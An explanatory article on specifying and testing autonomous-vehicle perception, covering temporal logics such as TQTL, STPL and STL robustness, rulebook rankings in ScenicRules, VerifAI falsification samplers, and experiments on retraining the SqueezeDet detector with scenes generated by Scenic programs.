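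A temporal logic can express "within one second" and "until". It adds operators such as "always" (written □), "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not". The standard temporal logics for vehicles work with a fixed list of signals, such as speed and distance, whereas the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues developed in 2018, therefore adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give this example:

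$$\begin{aligned}\Box\Big(x.\,\forall id@x.\;&\big(C(x,id)=\text{Cyclist}\,\wedge\,P(x,id)>0.7\big)\rightarrow\\ &\Box\big(y.\;(x\le y\le x+5)\rightarrow \big(C(y,id)=\text{Cyclist}\,\wedge\,P(y,id)>0.6\big)\big)\Big)\end{aligned}$$

Here *x* and *y* store frame numbers, *id* ranges over the objects in frame *x*, *C* is an object's class and *P* is the detector's confidence. In words, whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in each of the next five frames.

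Fainekos and colleagues checked the formula on the output of the detector SqueezeDet for a video from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The output violated the formula because it did not include the cyclist in frames 84 and 85. They then relaxed the requirement to also accept a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's last position, and the same output satisfied it. Which version is right depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the labels. A planner that only needs to know that something is there could use the relaxed version, but one that predicts speed from the class could not.

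A TQTL comparison such as *P* > 0.6 can also return a numerical margin instead of a yes or no, according to *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, Arizona State University's patent on the method. "There is an object" takes the largest value over the objects in the frame, and "for all objects" takes the smallest. A class mismatch has no natural margin, so it can count as minus infinity.

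TQTL has no way to express where one box lies relative to another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore combined it with a logic of regions to make Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One of their short formulas, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$\Box\,\forall id.\;\;\Big(\Box^{s}_{[0,3]}\;\sigma(id)\Big)\neq\varnothing$$

where σ(*id*) is the region inside the object's box. The operator □ˢ with the interval [0, 3] intersects that region over the current frame and the next three. In words, the boxes of every object must share some common area over any four consecutive frames, so objects can't jump across the image.

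The KITTI data that Hekmatnejad and colleagues print contains such a jump. In one frame, the box of object 3 runs from 522 to 632 pixels from the left edge. In the next, 0.04 seconds later, it runs from 877 to 972. The two boxes share no area, so the formula is false. The box jumped because the number 3 had passed to another pedestrian, who had been object 4 in the frame before. A per-image check would not have flagged the second box.

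None of these checks needs ground truth, so engineers can run them on ordinary recordings and even on human labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote an STPL formula for occlusion, which requires that if a confidently detected object disappears when it isn't near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. They used the formula to check the "largely occluded" labels in KITTI's 21 tracking sequences and found inconsistent labels in 17.

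Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take a lot of computation, but typical formulas take little. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) monitored two formulas while the driving simulator CARLA was running, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset. With ten objects in view, each formula took less than a millisecond per frame to check. One formula requires that any object detected away from the image's edges with confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. This catches flickering detections, but a correct detection can also violate it, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the image and the detector immediately reports her with high confidence.

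Conversely, a detector can be consistent but wrong. A detector that never reports the cyclist satisfies the TQTL formula, and so does one that labels a litter bin as a cyclist in every frame. Generated scenes can help catch these errors because they supply the true objects. STPL works on any stream of objects, including a mixture of detections and ground truth, so a tester can add the true objects to the stream and require, for example, that no visible pedestrian goes undetected for more than three frames in a row.

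### Requirements on the whole vehicle

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia place the requirement on the vehicle's behaviour, with no separate specification for the detector. Their 2017 paper on falsification considers an automatic emergency braking system in which a neural network detects obstacles and a controller applies the brakes. The distance between the vehicle and an obstacle ahead must stay above 5 metres throughout the run. A mistake by the network that doesn't affect this distance doesn't violate the requirement.

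The usual language for such requirements is signal temporal logic (STL). A run is a signal *x*, which gives the positions, speeds and other quantities at each time *t*. The simplest formula, μ, is an inequality *h*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 0 for some function *h*. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, give the full grammar as

$$\varphi ::= \top \;\mid\; \mu \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2$$

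The formula φ₁ *U*ᴵ φ₂ means that φ₂ is true at some time within the interval *I*, and that φ₁ holds until then. Two common operators are defined using *U*. "Eventually", *F*ᴵ φ, is short for ⊤ *U*ᴵ φ, where ⊤ means "true". "Always", *G*ᴵ φ, means that φ is true throughout the interval.

Each formula φ also has a robustness value at each time *t*, written ρ[φ](*t*), which measures how far the run is from breaking the requirement, or by how much it broke it:

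$$\begin{aligned}
\rho[\mu](t)&=h(x(t))\\
\rho[\neg\varphi](t)&=-\rho[\varphi](t)\\
\rho[\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2](t)&=\min\big\{\rho[\varphi_1](t),\,\rho[\varphi_2](t)\big\}\\
\rho[G_I\,\varphi](t)&=\min_{s\in t+I}\rho[\varphi](s)\\
\rho[F_I\,\varphi](t)&=\max_{s\in t+I}\rho[\varphi](s)\\
\rho[\varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2](t)&=\max_{s\in t+I}\,\min\Big\{\min_{t\le r<s}\rho[\varphi_1](r),\;\rho[\varphi_2](s)\Big\}
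\end{aligned}$$

Here *t* + *I* is the interval *I* counted from time *t*. For "the distance is always above 5 metres", *h* is the distance minus 5. Suppose a simulator records these distances:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 15.0 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Distance − 5 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.3 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the bottom row, so the robustness value is −0.8. The run violates the requirement by 0.8 metres at its worst moment. If the distance only had to exceed 5 metres at some point, the value would be the row's maximum, 10.0.

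The number is useful mainly because a search tool can use it to distinguish near misses from comfortable passes, then look for failures close to the near misses. *VERIFAI* supports this with metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL but builds on true-or-false statements instead of inequalities. Dreossi and colleagues implemented both a yes-or-no version of the logic and a numerical one.

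Robustness values have two weaknesses. First, they depend on the units when a requirement mixes quantities. Suppose a vehicle must stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle and below 14 metres per second, and in some run it clears these limits by 1.5 metres and 1 metre per second. The robustness value is the smaller number, 1, which comes from the speed. In kilometres per hour the speed margin is 3.6, so the value becomes 1.5, which comes from the distance. The verdict is the same, but a search guided by the value would focus on distance instead of speed. Second, the value covers only the moments the simulator records. If the vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and the simulator records ten steps per second, the distance changes by 2 metres between steps, so a short dip below 5 metres could go unnoticed.

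### Which level to choose

Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify the whole vehicle answers the objection about harmless and harmful errors well. A missed object on the far side of the junction no longer counts as a failure, but the box that is too short does if it leads to late braking. One *VERIFAI* experiment required a car to keep its distance from traffic cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. The search found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, although the requirement included nothing about detecting cones or colour.

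*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) applies the same idea to aircraft, judging the vision network of a taxiing aeroplane by whether the plane strays too far from the runway's centreline. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, use a table of how often a detector confuses one class with another to compute the probability that the vehicle meets its requirement.

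However, a vehicle-level result applies only to a particular combination of detector and controller. A cautious controller that brakes early can hide a poor detector, whose faults would appear only in a faster car. A violation also doesn't show which component is at fault. A company that sells detectors to several manufacturers needs a requirement on the detector alone. In an example from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, such a requirement has to specify whether the detector must classify every object within range of the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or every object above a certain size in pixels.

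It therefore makes sense to use both levels, deriving the per-image predicate from the vehicle's requirement where possible. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to react and another 14 to stop, so its detector could reasonably be required to find every car in its path within 30 metres. At 100 km/h, the stopping distance is about 83 metres, and missing a car 80 metres ahead is no longer harmless. The predicate can depend on the vehicle's speed because speed is one of the scene parameters.

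### Requirements that conflict

Chang and colleagues describe a video in which a scooter rider falls into the road in front of a Waymo car, and the car swerves into the next lane, nearly entering the oncoming traffic. The car breaks the requirement to stay in its lane to meet the more important requirement not to hit anyone. If a tester joined the two requirements with "and", this run would count as a failure, just like a run in which the car hit the rider.

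*ScenicRules* (February 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It combines Scenic scenario programs with 19 driving rules, which cover collisions, clearance, speed, lane keeping, progress and passenger comfort. Most of the rules are STL formulas. Each rule also has a violation score, which is often more refined than plain robustness. For example, Chang and colleagues add the square of the car's distance from the road to the area of the car outside the drivable region, because that area stops growing once the whole car is off the road.

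A structure called a rulebook ranks the rules, and it allows ties. If *m*ᵣ is the number of rules ranked below rule *r*, then breaking *r* costs 2 to the power *m*ᵣ, and the error value of a run is the sum over all the rules that it breaks:

$$\text{error value}=\sum_{r\ \text{broken}}2^{m_r}$$

In an example with four rules, "no collision" has three rules below it, and breaking it adds 8 to a run's error value. Breaking the next rule, which has two below it, adds 4, and breaking either of the last two, which are tied, adds 1. A run with a collision and too little clearance on the right, which breaks one of the tied rules, has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. A collision adds more than breaking the other three rules together (8 against 6), so no combination of lesser violations can outweigh it. But the error value doesn't depend on how badly a run breaks each rule, so a gentle bump and a crash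 at full speed both add 8.

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank 19 rules, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. They tested the ranking on an existing dataset in which people had compared pairs of driving trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rulebook matched the human preference on 80.9% of pairs. A random forest (a standard machine-learning model) trained on the same kind of data reached 82.3%, and a typical annotator agreed with the group about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

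Some of the disagreements are about blame. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The rulebook ranks swerving to restore the clearance above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Small changes in a rule's wording also affect agreement. The rule about staying on the correct side of the road applies to the whole car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points.

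They then tested two driving agents, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in the simulator MetaDrive. They used 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, with 30 runs of each. Depending on the agent and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of runs were counterexamples. A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, including the ones about comfort, so the error values, where 1 means breaking every rule, are more informative. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the two agents were about equal, at 0.127 for the planner and 0.134 for the trained policy. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner was much worse, at 0.470 against 0.252.

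A single scenario program could produce very different failures. In one program, the car under test drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left across its path. The tested car failed to yield and crashed in one run. In another, it swerved and avoided the crash but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road, and it would have passed if the only requirement had been "no collision".

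## How are the scenes that make a system fail found?

A scenario program can produce far more scenes than anyone can simulate, so it matters which ones a tester tries. Suppose one scene in 10,000 makes a vehicle fail. With 1,000 random runs, the chance of including such a scene is less than 10%, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. At 30 seconds per run, that would take one simulator more than ten days. Research on falsification is largely about finding failures with fewer runs.

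### The VerifAI loop

VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues released in 2019, needs a system that a simulator can run, a description of its environment (usually a Scenic program) and a requirement. It then repeats the following steps:

1. A sampler picks a value for each scene parameter.
2. The simulator sets up that scene, runs it and returns the path of every object.
3. A monitor computes the robustness value of the requirement for that run.
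4. VerifAI records the parameters and the robustness value in a table.
5. The sampler picks the next values, with or without using the table.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box. It doesn't need the equations of motion or the weights of the neural network, so the same loop works with very different simulators. However, it can get information about the system only by running it. Engineers can also analyse the table afterwards, for example to choose images for retraining.

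Active samplers use earlier results to choose new scenes, while passive samplers ignore them. Dreossi and colleagues used active samplers to find a scene in which a network missed traffic cones in front of a broken-down orange car. The search varied the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the tested car's cruising speed and reaction time. The controller was supposed to change lanes once the network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. In the failing run, the tested car began to change lanes too late and hit the broken-down car.

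### A right turn in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test a driving agent in CARLA. Their Scenic program describes a right turn at a four-way intersection. As the tested car approaches, its light turns green, but another car runs the red light on the crossing road. The two cars must stay more than 5 metres apart throughout.

The program draws three things uniformly at random: the intersection, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second), and the distance between the two cars when the light changes (10 to 30 metres). Fremont and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs on each of two maps. About 21% violated the requirement on one map and 17% on the other. The sampling error on each figure is less than two percentage points, so the difference between the maps is probably real.

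The distance at which the light changed had the most influence, and most failures occurred between 15 and 25 metres. (The 2020 preprint gives the range of this parameter as 10 to 20 metres, which is inconsistent with failures at 25, but the journal version gives 10 to 30.) Among intersections, the agent failed most often at those with four-lane roads and a turn radius of about 6.5 metres. When Fremont and colleagues tested the agent again at such intersections, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment.

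This agent had a planner and a controller but no perception component, so the experiment demonstrates the search method but doesn't test perception. The percentages also don't describe ordinary driving, since a car runs a red light in every trial.

### Searching without feedback

The right-turn experiment used uniform sampling, which is the best choice for estimating a failure probability because the runs are independent and follow a known distribution. Uniform sampling is also good enough for finding common failures. At a failure rate of 21%, a tester needs about five runs on average to find the first failure.

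For more even coverage, a tester can use a Halton sequence, as Paracosm does. To get the *n*th value in base *b*, write *n* in that base and mirror its digits behind the point:

$$n=\sum_i d_i\,b^{\,i}\quad\Rightarrow\quad h_b(n)=\sum_i d_i\,b^{-i-1}$$

For example, 6 is 110 in binary. Mirrored, it becomes 0.011, which is 3/8. Each parameter gets its own prime base. Using base 2 for the distance and base 3 for the speed in the right-turn scenario, the first six runs would be:

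| Run | Base 2 | Base 3 | Distance when the light changes (m) | Speed of crossing car (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 20.0 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 25.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 17.5 | 6.6 |

Each new distance falls into a gap between the earlier ones, so a tester can stop at any point and still have decent coverage, unlike with a grid filled in row by row. Halton sampling suits a first look at a system with a few parameters, when nobody knows where the failures are. It works less well with many parameters, because points generated with large bases take a long time to spread out. The seventh and eighth parameters use bases 17 and 19, and their first 16 points are (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, all on one straight line.

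### Searching with feedback

Cross-entropy sampling starts with a distribution over the parameters and shifts it toward the runs that went worst. Suppose a tester divides the light-change distance into four buckets, each 5 metres wide, and gives each a probability of 0.25. One round then looks like this:

- Draw 40 runs from the current distribution and simulate them.
- Keep the 10 runs with the lowest robustness values. Say that 1, 5, 3 and 1 of them come from the four buckets.
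- Refit the distribution by moving each probability toward that bucket's share of the kept runs.
- Repeat with the new distribution.

If *k*ⱼ of the *K* kept runs fall in bucket *j*, the refitting rule is

$$p_j\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,p_j+\alpha\,\frac{k_j}{K}$$

With α = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.175, 0.375, 0.275 and 0.175, so 26 of the next 40 runs should fall between 15 and 25 metres, up from 20. The method is named after the cross-entropy between the kept runs and the fitted distribution, which the shares *k*ⱼ/*K* minimise.

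The search keeps the worst runs, not only the violations, so it can make progress before it finds a failure. If the factor α were 1, a bucket with no kept runs would drop to zero probability, and the search would never sample from it again.

VerifAI's version fits each parameter separately, which can waste runs. Suppose the system fails when a car is slow and the light changes early, or when a car is fast and the light changes late. The fitted distribution would make slow and fast cars more likely, and early and late changes too, but it would produce harmless combinations, such as a slow car with a late change, as often as dangerous ones.

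Bayesian optimisation instead builds a statistical model of the robustness value across the parameter space, usually a Gaussian process. For any untried scene *x*, the model gives a prediction *m*(*x*) and an uncertainty *s*(*x*). A common rule is to simulate the scene with the lowest value of *m*(*x*) − 2*s*(*x*) next. If the model predicts 2.0 ± 0.3 for one scene and 3.0 ± 1.5 for another, the scores are 1.4 and 0.0, so the search tries the second scene because its robustness could be much lower than predicted.

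This suits slow simulations with a few parameters, where it is worth using some computation to choose each run. However, the standard model assumes that similar scenes have similar robustness values, which may not hold for perception. A slight change in a car's colour may make a detector miss the cones in front of the car, causing a sudden drop in the robustness value.

The *Search Techniques* page of VerifAI's documentation also lists simulated annealing, which moves from scene to scene, usually toward ones where the vehicle performs worse.

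### Adaptive search inside a Scenic program

A Scenic program defines one fixed distribution, while an active sampler changes its distribution based on earlier results. For example, if a detector fails on steeply tilted cars, the sampler may start to favour angles near 20 degrees. The scenes then no longer follow the density in the program for the badly parked car, but keeping to that density would prevent the sampler from using the earlier results.

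Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, resolved this conflict by letting an author hand over individual parameters to an outside sampler. In the badly parked car program, this takes one extra line and one changed word:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * VerifaiRange(10, 20) deg
```

The first line selects cross-entropy sampling; without it, VerifAI uses a Halton sequence. Replacing `Range` with `VerifaiRange` lets VerifAI choose the size of the angle. Scenic still draws the angle's sign, the point on the curb and the colour of the car at random.

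Scenic uses rejection sampling, so if the sampler proposes an angle at which the car sticks out of the permitted region, Scenic discards the scene before simulating it and has no robustness value to return. It returns a special value instead to mark the rejection, which a program can choose as described in Scenic's documentation. A user who suspects that a certain value causes failures can start the cross-entropy search from a chosen distribution, such as a normal distribution around that value.

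When a search uses earlier results to choose the next scenes, the share of runs that fail no longer estimates the probability of failure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested the same emergency-braking scenario with several search strategies. About 20% of the runs failed with one strategy and 60% with another. The driving system and the parameter ranges were the same, so the difference came from where each strategy searched.

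### Several requirements at once

Vehicles have to meet many requirements, and merging them into one can leave a search with little information to guide it. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) placed a tested car and five others around an intersection. The tested car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of the others. When a run counted as unsafe only if it broke all five requirements, cross-entropy sampling found no counterexamples. The robustness value of this combination is the largest of the five margins, so a run that breaks four requirements gets the same score as a run that breaks none if the largest margin is the same in both.

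Their alternative keeps the requirements separate and ranks them in a rulebook, the structure that ScenicRules later used. It also replaces cross-entropy with a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machine to play. Each bucket of parameter values is one machine. In the version for a single requirement, the sampler picks the bucket with the highest value of

$$Q_j=\hat\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}$$

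where μ̂ⱼ is the share of runs in bucket *j* that were counterexamples, *T*ⱼ is the number of runs in that bucket, and *t* is the total number of runs. Suppose that after 100 runs one bucket has 20 counterexamples in 40 runs, and another has none in 4. Their scores are 0.98 and 1.52, so the sampler tries the second bucket again. It has failed to produce anything so far, but four runs are too few to write it off.

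When there are several requirements, the sampler rewards the buckets that have produced the worst combinations of violations so far, according to the rulebook. With a ranking, it found violations of four of the five requirements, and of all five when several simulations ran in parallel. Without a ranking, it found violations of three, and of four when simulations ran in parallel.

### Making each run cheaper

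Viswanadha and colleagues also ran five simulators in parallel, which completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in half an hour. Using a simpler simulator also allows more runs, but it can miss important failures. In Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking tests, a simple simulator completed an average of 663 runs per search, compared with 360 in CARLA. Searching in the simple simulator led to only 17 failures that were confirmed in CARLA, while searching directly in CARLA found 76. The simple simulator gives the vehicle the true positions of obstacles, whereas in CARLA the vehicle has to detect them with simulated lidar.

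SimFusion searches for failures with two simulators, one of which needs more compute than the other. Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios from three case studies in both simulators, and trained a classifier for each case study to predict when the two would agree on whether the vehicle fails. During the search, a scenario runs in the low-compute simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the high-compute one otherwise. The evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, combines the parameters of the most dangerous ones, and adds small random changes.

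In the same search time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the slower simulator, with 31% fewer runs in that simulator. The search time excludes training the classifier, which took 7.4 hours of simulation for one of the two driving systems, but a team can spread that time over many searches. Passes in the faster simulator are also less trustworthy. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of emergency-braking runs that had passed there and repeated them in CARLA, where 20% failed.

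Even an expensive simulator can introduce failures that the driving system did not cause. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators.

### One failure found a hundred times

Once a search finds a failure, it tends to keep finding the same one. If a detector fails whenever a parked car's tilt exceeds 18 degrees, a cross-entropy search may return hundreds of scenes with tilts between 18 and 20 degrees. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in a slight rotation of a piece of luggage. Many examples of one failure are useful for retraining, but they make the number of counterexamples a misleading measure of how thorough the test was.

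The emergency-braking results from SimFusion show how large the effect can be. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by what happened in the run, using features such as the smallest distance, the speed at that moment and the hardest braking. They then counted how many groups each method had reached:

| Search method | Failures per search | Share of failure groups reached |
|---|---|---|
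| CARLA only | 76 | 60% |
| Learned model predicts the outcome, CARLA when unsure | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% |

The second method found twice as many failures as the first but less than a fifth as many kinds of failure. The 94% is a share of only the groups that the compared methods found between them, so it excludes any kind of failure that none of them found. It also excludes kinds with fewer than three examples, the minimum for a group.

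The most direct remedy is a diversity constraint. The search must find a scene that violates the requirement and also lies at least some distance *d* from every counterexample *x*ᵢ found so far:

$$\rho(x)<0\quad\text{and}\quad \min_i\lVert x-x_i\rVert\ge d$$

If *d* is half a degree, the range from 18 to 20 degrees can yield at most five counterexamples, after which the search has to move outside that range. With several parameters, someone has to decide how many degrees of tilt are equivalent to a metre of distance, usually by scaling each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1.

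A weaker measure is to build some exploration into the sampler. In Viswanadha and colleagues' comparison, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy but spread them more widely. Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers when the goal is a diverse set of counterexamples.

Distance between scenes only approximates a difference in cause, though. The merging failure in the right-turn experiment could occur at very different speeds, and a diversity constraint would count each occurrence as a new failure. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore removes near-duplicates after the search and groups the remaining failures by the sequence of events, such as the car ahead braking in the same lane. Chang and colleagues count the distinct combinations of rules that the runs break. In the common scenarios with a pedestrian, their trained policy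 broke at least one rule in about 2,900 of 3,000 runs, but there were only 350 distinct combinations among them.

Diversity also matters in the choice of scenario programs, because a sampler can only produce scenes that its program allows. For scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, Chang and colleagues listed 3,232 possible combinations of manoeuvres and relative positions, and described each by seven entries, such as "turning left" or "ahead of the tested car". They could test only 100. Their algorithm repeatedly added the combination that differed most from those already chosen, until every combination left out differed from a chosen one in at most two entries. The chosen combinations cover the list well, but the list omits hazards such as a mattress on the road. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 survey of 91 studies by Song, Ye and colleagues,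 still describes finding all the relevant scenarios as a major challenge.

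## What do generated test sets reveal, and does retraining on the failures help?

The earliest experiments on these questions tested SqueezeDet, a small, fast car detector from 2016. Much better detectors now exist, so its scores are of historical interest, but the experiments show how engineers can use a scenario program to find a weakness, trace its causes and generate training images to fix it.

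### Testing by condition

Fremont and colleagues began with general programs for scenes of one to four cars, each facing within 10 degrees of the road's direction. They generated 1,000 images for each number of cars, trained the detector on all 4,000, and tested it on 200 new images from the same programs. They then fixed the hour and the weather to produce two special test sets:

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
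|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights, only the detector's precision dropped. Badly placed boxes would have lowered recall too, so the additional errors must mostly be extra boxes. For every ten correct boxes, the detector returned about two wrong ones on the generic set and almost four on rainy nights. In a vehicle, this would mean more unnecessary braking rather than more missed cars.

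Fremont and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few rainy nights, because rain is less common than sunshine in their library's default weather. They didn't test this by adding more rainy nights. Their special test set also changes the hour and the weather together, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. Two more programs, one for dry nights and one for rainy noons, would have separated them.

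The team derived its road map from a picture of the game world, and errors in the map put some cars on pavements or medians. People removed the images with these errors by hand, so the test sets were not quite pure samples from the programs.

### Tracing one failure

In one scene, the detector labelled a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, as three cars. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that kept most of this scene fixed and varied the rest, then generated 150 images from each. The detector almost always found the car (recall was at least 98.6%), so low precision means it added extra boxes. If precision stays low when a feature varies, that feature probably has little to do with the failure.

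| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, heading and colour, by a small amount | 62.8% |
| Position, any distance and angle | 67.5% |
| Position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position, staying close | 53.1% |
| Position, staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Position and model, staying close | 58.6% |

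Precision on the original image was 33%. Changing the car's model and colour raised it most, and changing the background raised it least. Results from the later programs suggested that distance and angle also mattered. With the apparent angle fixed, precision was 58.9% for cars at any distance but 52.4% for close ones. Letting the angle vary raised the 58.9% to 67.5%. The team concluded that closeness, viewing angle and car model all contributed to the failure.

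This evidence is weaker than it looks. An image with one car usually scores 33%, 50% or 100%, so with 150 images per program, a six-point difference is only about twice the sampling error. The effect of the background is also unclear. If the background were irrelevant, varying it along with the car's model and colour should have left precision near 80.3%, but it was only 61.3%. The original spot on the map probably mattered in some way that the nine programs did not isolate.

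### Finding rules automatically

Writing nine programs by hand for one bad image is slow. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, automated the search for causes. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the same game and wrote four Scenic programs for difficult situations. They generated 950 images from each program and marked an image correct if the detector's F1 score on it (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was above 0.8. This gave them a table of each image's scene parameters and result.

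Kim and colleagues then extracted rules from the table in two ways. A decision tree repeatedly splits the rows at the parameter value that best separates correct images from failures, and each path through the tree is a rule. The anchors method starts from a single image and looks for a few conditions that are enough to make the same result very likely. It has to try many variations of the scene, which would be slow with a game engine, so they ran it on a random forest they had trained to predict the detector's results from the scene parameters.

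A rule about scene parameters can go straight back into the scenario program. Kim and colleagues added the best failure rule to each program, generated 500 new images and measured how often the detector failed:

| Situation | Failure rate, original program | Failure rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car sticking out over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hidden by another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
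| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

For the traffic island, the failure rule required the other car to be a particular model and within 8.84 metres. The success rule amounted to the car being more than 11 metres away, and the detector was correct in 89.4% of the scenes that met it. Surprisingly, the detector did better on distant cars than on close ones, but this fits the three-box failure, which occurred when the same network was trained on a different set.

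Some failure rules are too narrow to be useful explanations. The rule for the car cutting in specifies the models of three cars and ranges for three of their colour values. If the program draws models and colours uniformly, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies it. Kim and colleagues give this rule a coverage of 87%, so they must measure coverage differently. They also report that the failure rules had very low recall on separate test images, in some cases zero. A typical rule therefore describes a small set of scenes where the detector usually fails, and most failures lie outside that set.

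The method can only find causes that appear in the table. In the junction scenes, the game added pedestrians that the program hadn't specified, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The rules couldn't include these pedestrians because the game didn't report them. The camera also stayed at one place and angle in each program, so the rules may not apply elsewhere on the map. Kim and colleagues suggest retraining on the new images but report no results from doing so.

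### Replacing part of the training set

Fremont and colleagues did retrain after the three-box failure. They replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with new ones, and tested on 400 generic images:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

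Retraining on images of close cars raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by about one point. The more specific program, which also fixed the angle, helped much less, perhaps because the detector overfitted to the narrow range of angles. The test images were drawn at random from the general programs, so the gain isn't limited to scenes like the failed one.

The comparison with ordinary augmentation is less fair. Fremont and colleagues made all 400 altered copies by cropping, flipping and blurring one image, so a tenth of the training set showed the same car in the same place. Altering 400 different images would have made a stronger comparison. They also report no spread for these figures, and in their other experiments the precision of the same network typically varied by one to four points between training runs. The improvement from 82.9% to 87.4% is promising but could partly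 be luck.

Their experiment on overlapping cars is more careful. Its starting point was "Driving in the Matrix", a dataset that Matthew Johnson-Roberson and colleagues published in 2017. They had let the game's own drivers roam around Grand Theft Auto V while a program took screenshots, and had shown that a detector trained on the results works well on real photographs. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these images. They then replaced 250 of them, or 5%, with scenes from a short Scenic program that puts one car partly behind another. They did this eight times with different random selections:

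| Score | Trained on Matrix images only | Trained with 5% overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on Matrix images | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Recall on Matrix images | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Precision on overlapping cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall on overlapping cars | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, with no loss on the original kind of image. How firm this is depends on what "±" means, which the paper doesn't define. If it is the standard deviation over the eight runs, the standard error of the difference is

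$$\sqrt{\frac{6.1^2+3.2^2}{8}}\approx 2.4$$

and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 11 points. In that case the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If "±" is already a standard error, the uncertainty is 6.9 points and the result could easily be chance. The 1.6-point gain in recall is within the noise on either reading.

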